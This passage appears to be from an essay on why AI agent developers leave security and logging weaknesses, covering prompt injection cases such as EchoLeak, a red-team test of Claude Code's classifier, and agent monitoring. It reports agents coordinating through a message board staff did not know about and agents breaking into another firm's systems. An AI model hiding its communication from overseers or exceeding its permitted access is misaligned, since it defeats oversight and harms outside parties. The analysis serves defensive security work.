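If nobody knows how to solve a problem, incentives can't explain why a developer hasn't solved it. Prompt injection is one such problem, because models have no firm boundary between data and instructions. Tracing which source a model relied on is another. Defences outside the model can limit the damage from prompt injection, but they often stop an agent from finishing tasks that need both untrusted and confidential data.

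Most of the failures in the eight cases were more ordinary. The table shows whether a remedy was available at the time. It leaves out the surveys of organisations, which measured opinions.

| Case | Weakness | Was a remedy available? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | No published safety results for most products | Yes, several developers published theirs |
| OpenClaw | Special trust for visitors who came through a proxy | Yes, the project corrected it in January 2026 |
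| Model Context Protocol | Remote servers open without credentials | Yes, thousands of other servers required them |
| EchoLeak | The model followed instructions in an email | No reliable one |
| EchoLeak | The reply could load an outside image | Probably, through stricter limits on image addresses |
| Copilot audit log | Copilot read files without listing them | Yes, Microsoft repaired it |
| Drift | Stolen tokens worked from any address | Yes, Okta had restricted the addresses |
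| Agent traces | Prompts and tool results not recorded | Yes, as an option |
| Agent traces | No proof of what influenced an answer | No |

Technical difficulty is the main explanation in only two of the nine rows. This count doesn't measure the whole market, because the cases are a small selection chosen for variety. A remedy also looks more obvious after somebody has found the flaw. Microsoft, for example, presumably didn't know in 2024 that attackers could route data through its Teams service.

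The unsolved problems appear in only two rows, but they matter more than that because a developer that can't fix the model has more reason to get the ordinary protections right.

### Is early release a form of testing?

Developers could reply that releasing early is good for security. Anderson gives an argument for this, although he was making a point about attackers. He imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to appear on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with ten million hours finds thousands, but probably not the attacker's, because different testers find different bugs.

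Anderson says the defender has a 10 per cent chance of finding the attacker's bug within a year. By his own figures the chance is 1 per cent (ten million hours divided by a billion), which makes his argument stronger.

The total time many different people spend using an agent therefore matters more than the skill of a small team. Twenty employees who test an agent for three months spend roughly 10,000 hours on it. If 20,000 users each run it for an hour a day, they pass that total on the first day. OpenClaw seems to support this, since the public list of its flaws passed 100 within about three months of its sudden growth.

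But most users are trying to get work done and wouldn't recognise a security flaw, and attackers get access the same day they do. Finding a flaw helps only if owners install the fix, and many OpenClaw owners were slow to do so.

A more serious objection is that early products also put people at risk who never chose to try them. Cloudflare's customers had pasted keys into support cases without choosing Drift, and Hugging Face never volunteered for OpenAI's tests. Harm that falls on outsiders in this way is an externality, a concept Anderson and Moore treat as foundational in the economics of security. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer but hardly $1 to stop it from attacking someone else's. Willing testers likewise give too little weight to harm to others, so their consent doesn't settle whether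 a release is acceptable.

A developer can get much of the benefit with less harm by widening access in stages. Anthropic first offered Claude Code's automatic mode in March 2026 as an optional preview for one group of customers and made it the default five months later. Between the two releases, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it for two weeks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Even a limited preview can expose outsiders if the testers connect it to real mailboxes, so the earliest stages are safest with invented data.

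### Do the same causes explain weak logs?

Most agent telemetry suits the engineers who build and run the product. The fields that OpenTelemetry recommends help them find a slow step or explain a large bill, tasks that come up every week. An investigator would need the optional fields, which may go unused for years.

Security comes second in good part because buyers cannot judge the quality of a product's security. A customer reading a log cannot tell that entries are missing. Datadog found the gaps in Copilot Studio's logs only by deliberately testing for them, which few buyers would do before signing a contract.

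Another reason is that responsibility is divided. The developer decides what the agent records, but the deployer has to explain a leak to its customers. A detailed log also creates legal and security risks for the company that keeps it.

The other explanations are weaker. Usability doesn't explain much, because logging doesn't interrupt users. Competition probably matters only because engineers busy with new features have less time for records no customer has asked about. Technical difficulty explains why a log can't prove what influenced an answer, but not why it omits a file the agent opened. Privacy and storage costs are better reasons for leaving data out of a log, and they would remain even if every developer had perfect incentives.

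OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in shows how much cost and attention matter on their own. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it had nobody to pass the security work to. Fortune (2026) reports that its agents still worked together for months by leaving notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called close attention to agents' logs and traces "101 of agent monitoring".

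OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to several stages that automatically escalate possible problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead at about 20 per cent. That overhead is reasonable for a company whose agents have broken into another firm's systems, but a business whose agent only sorts invoices might decide that a basic record of its tool calls is enough.
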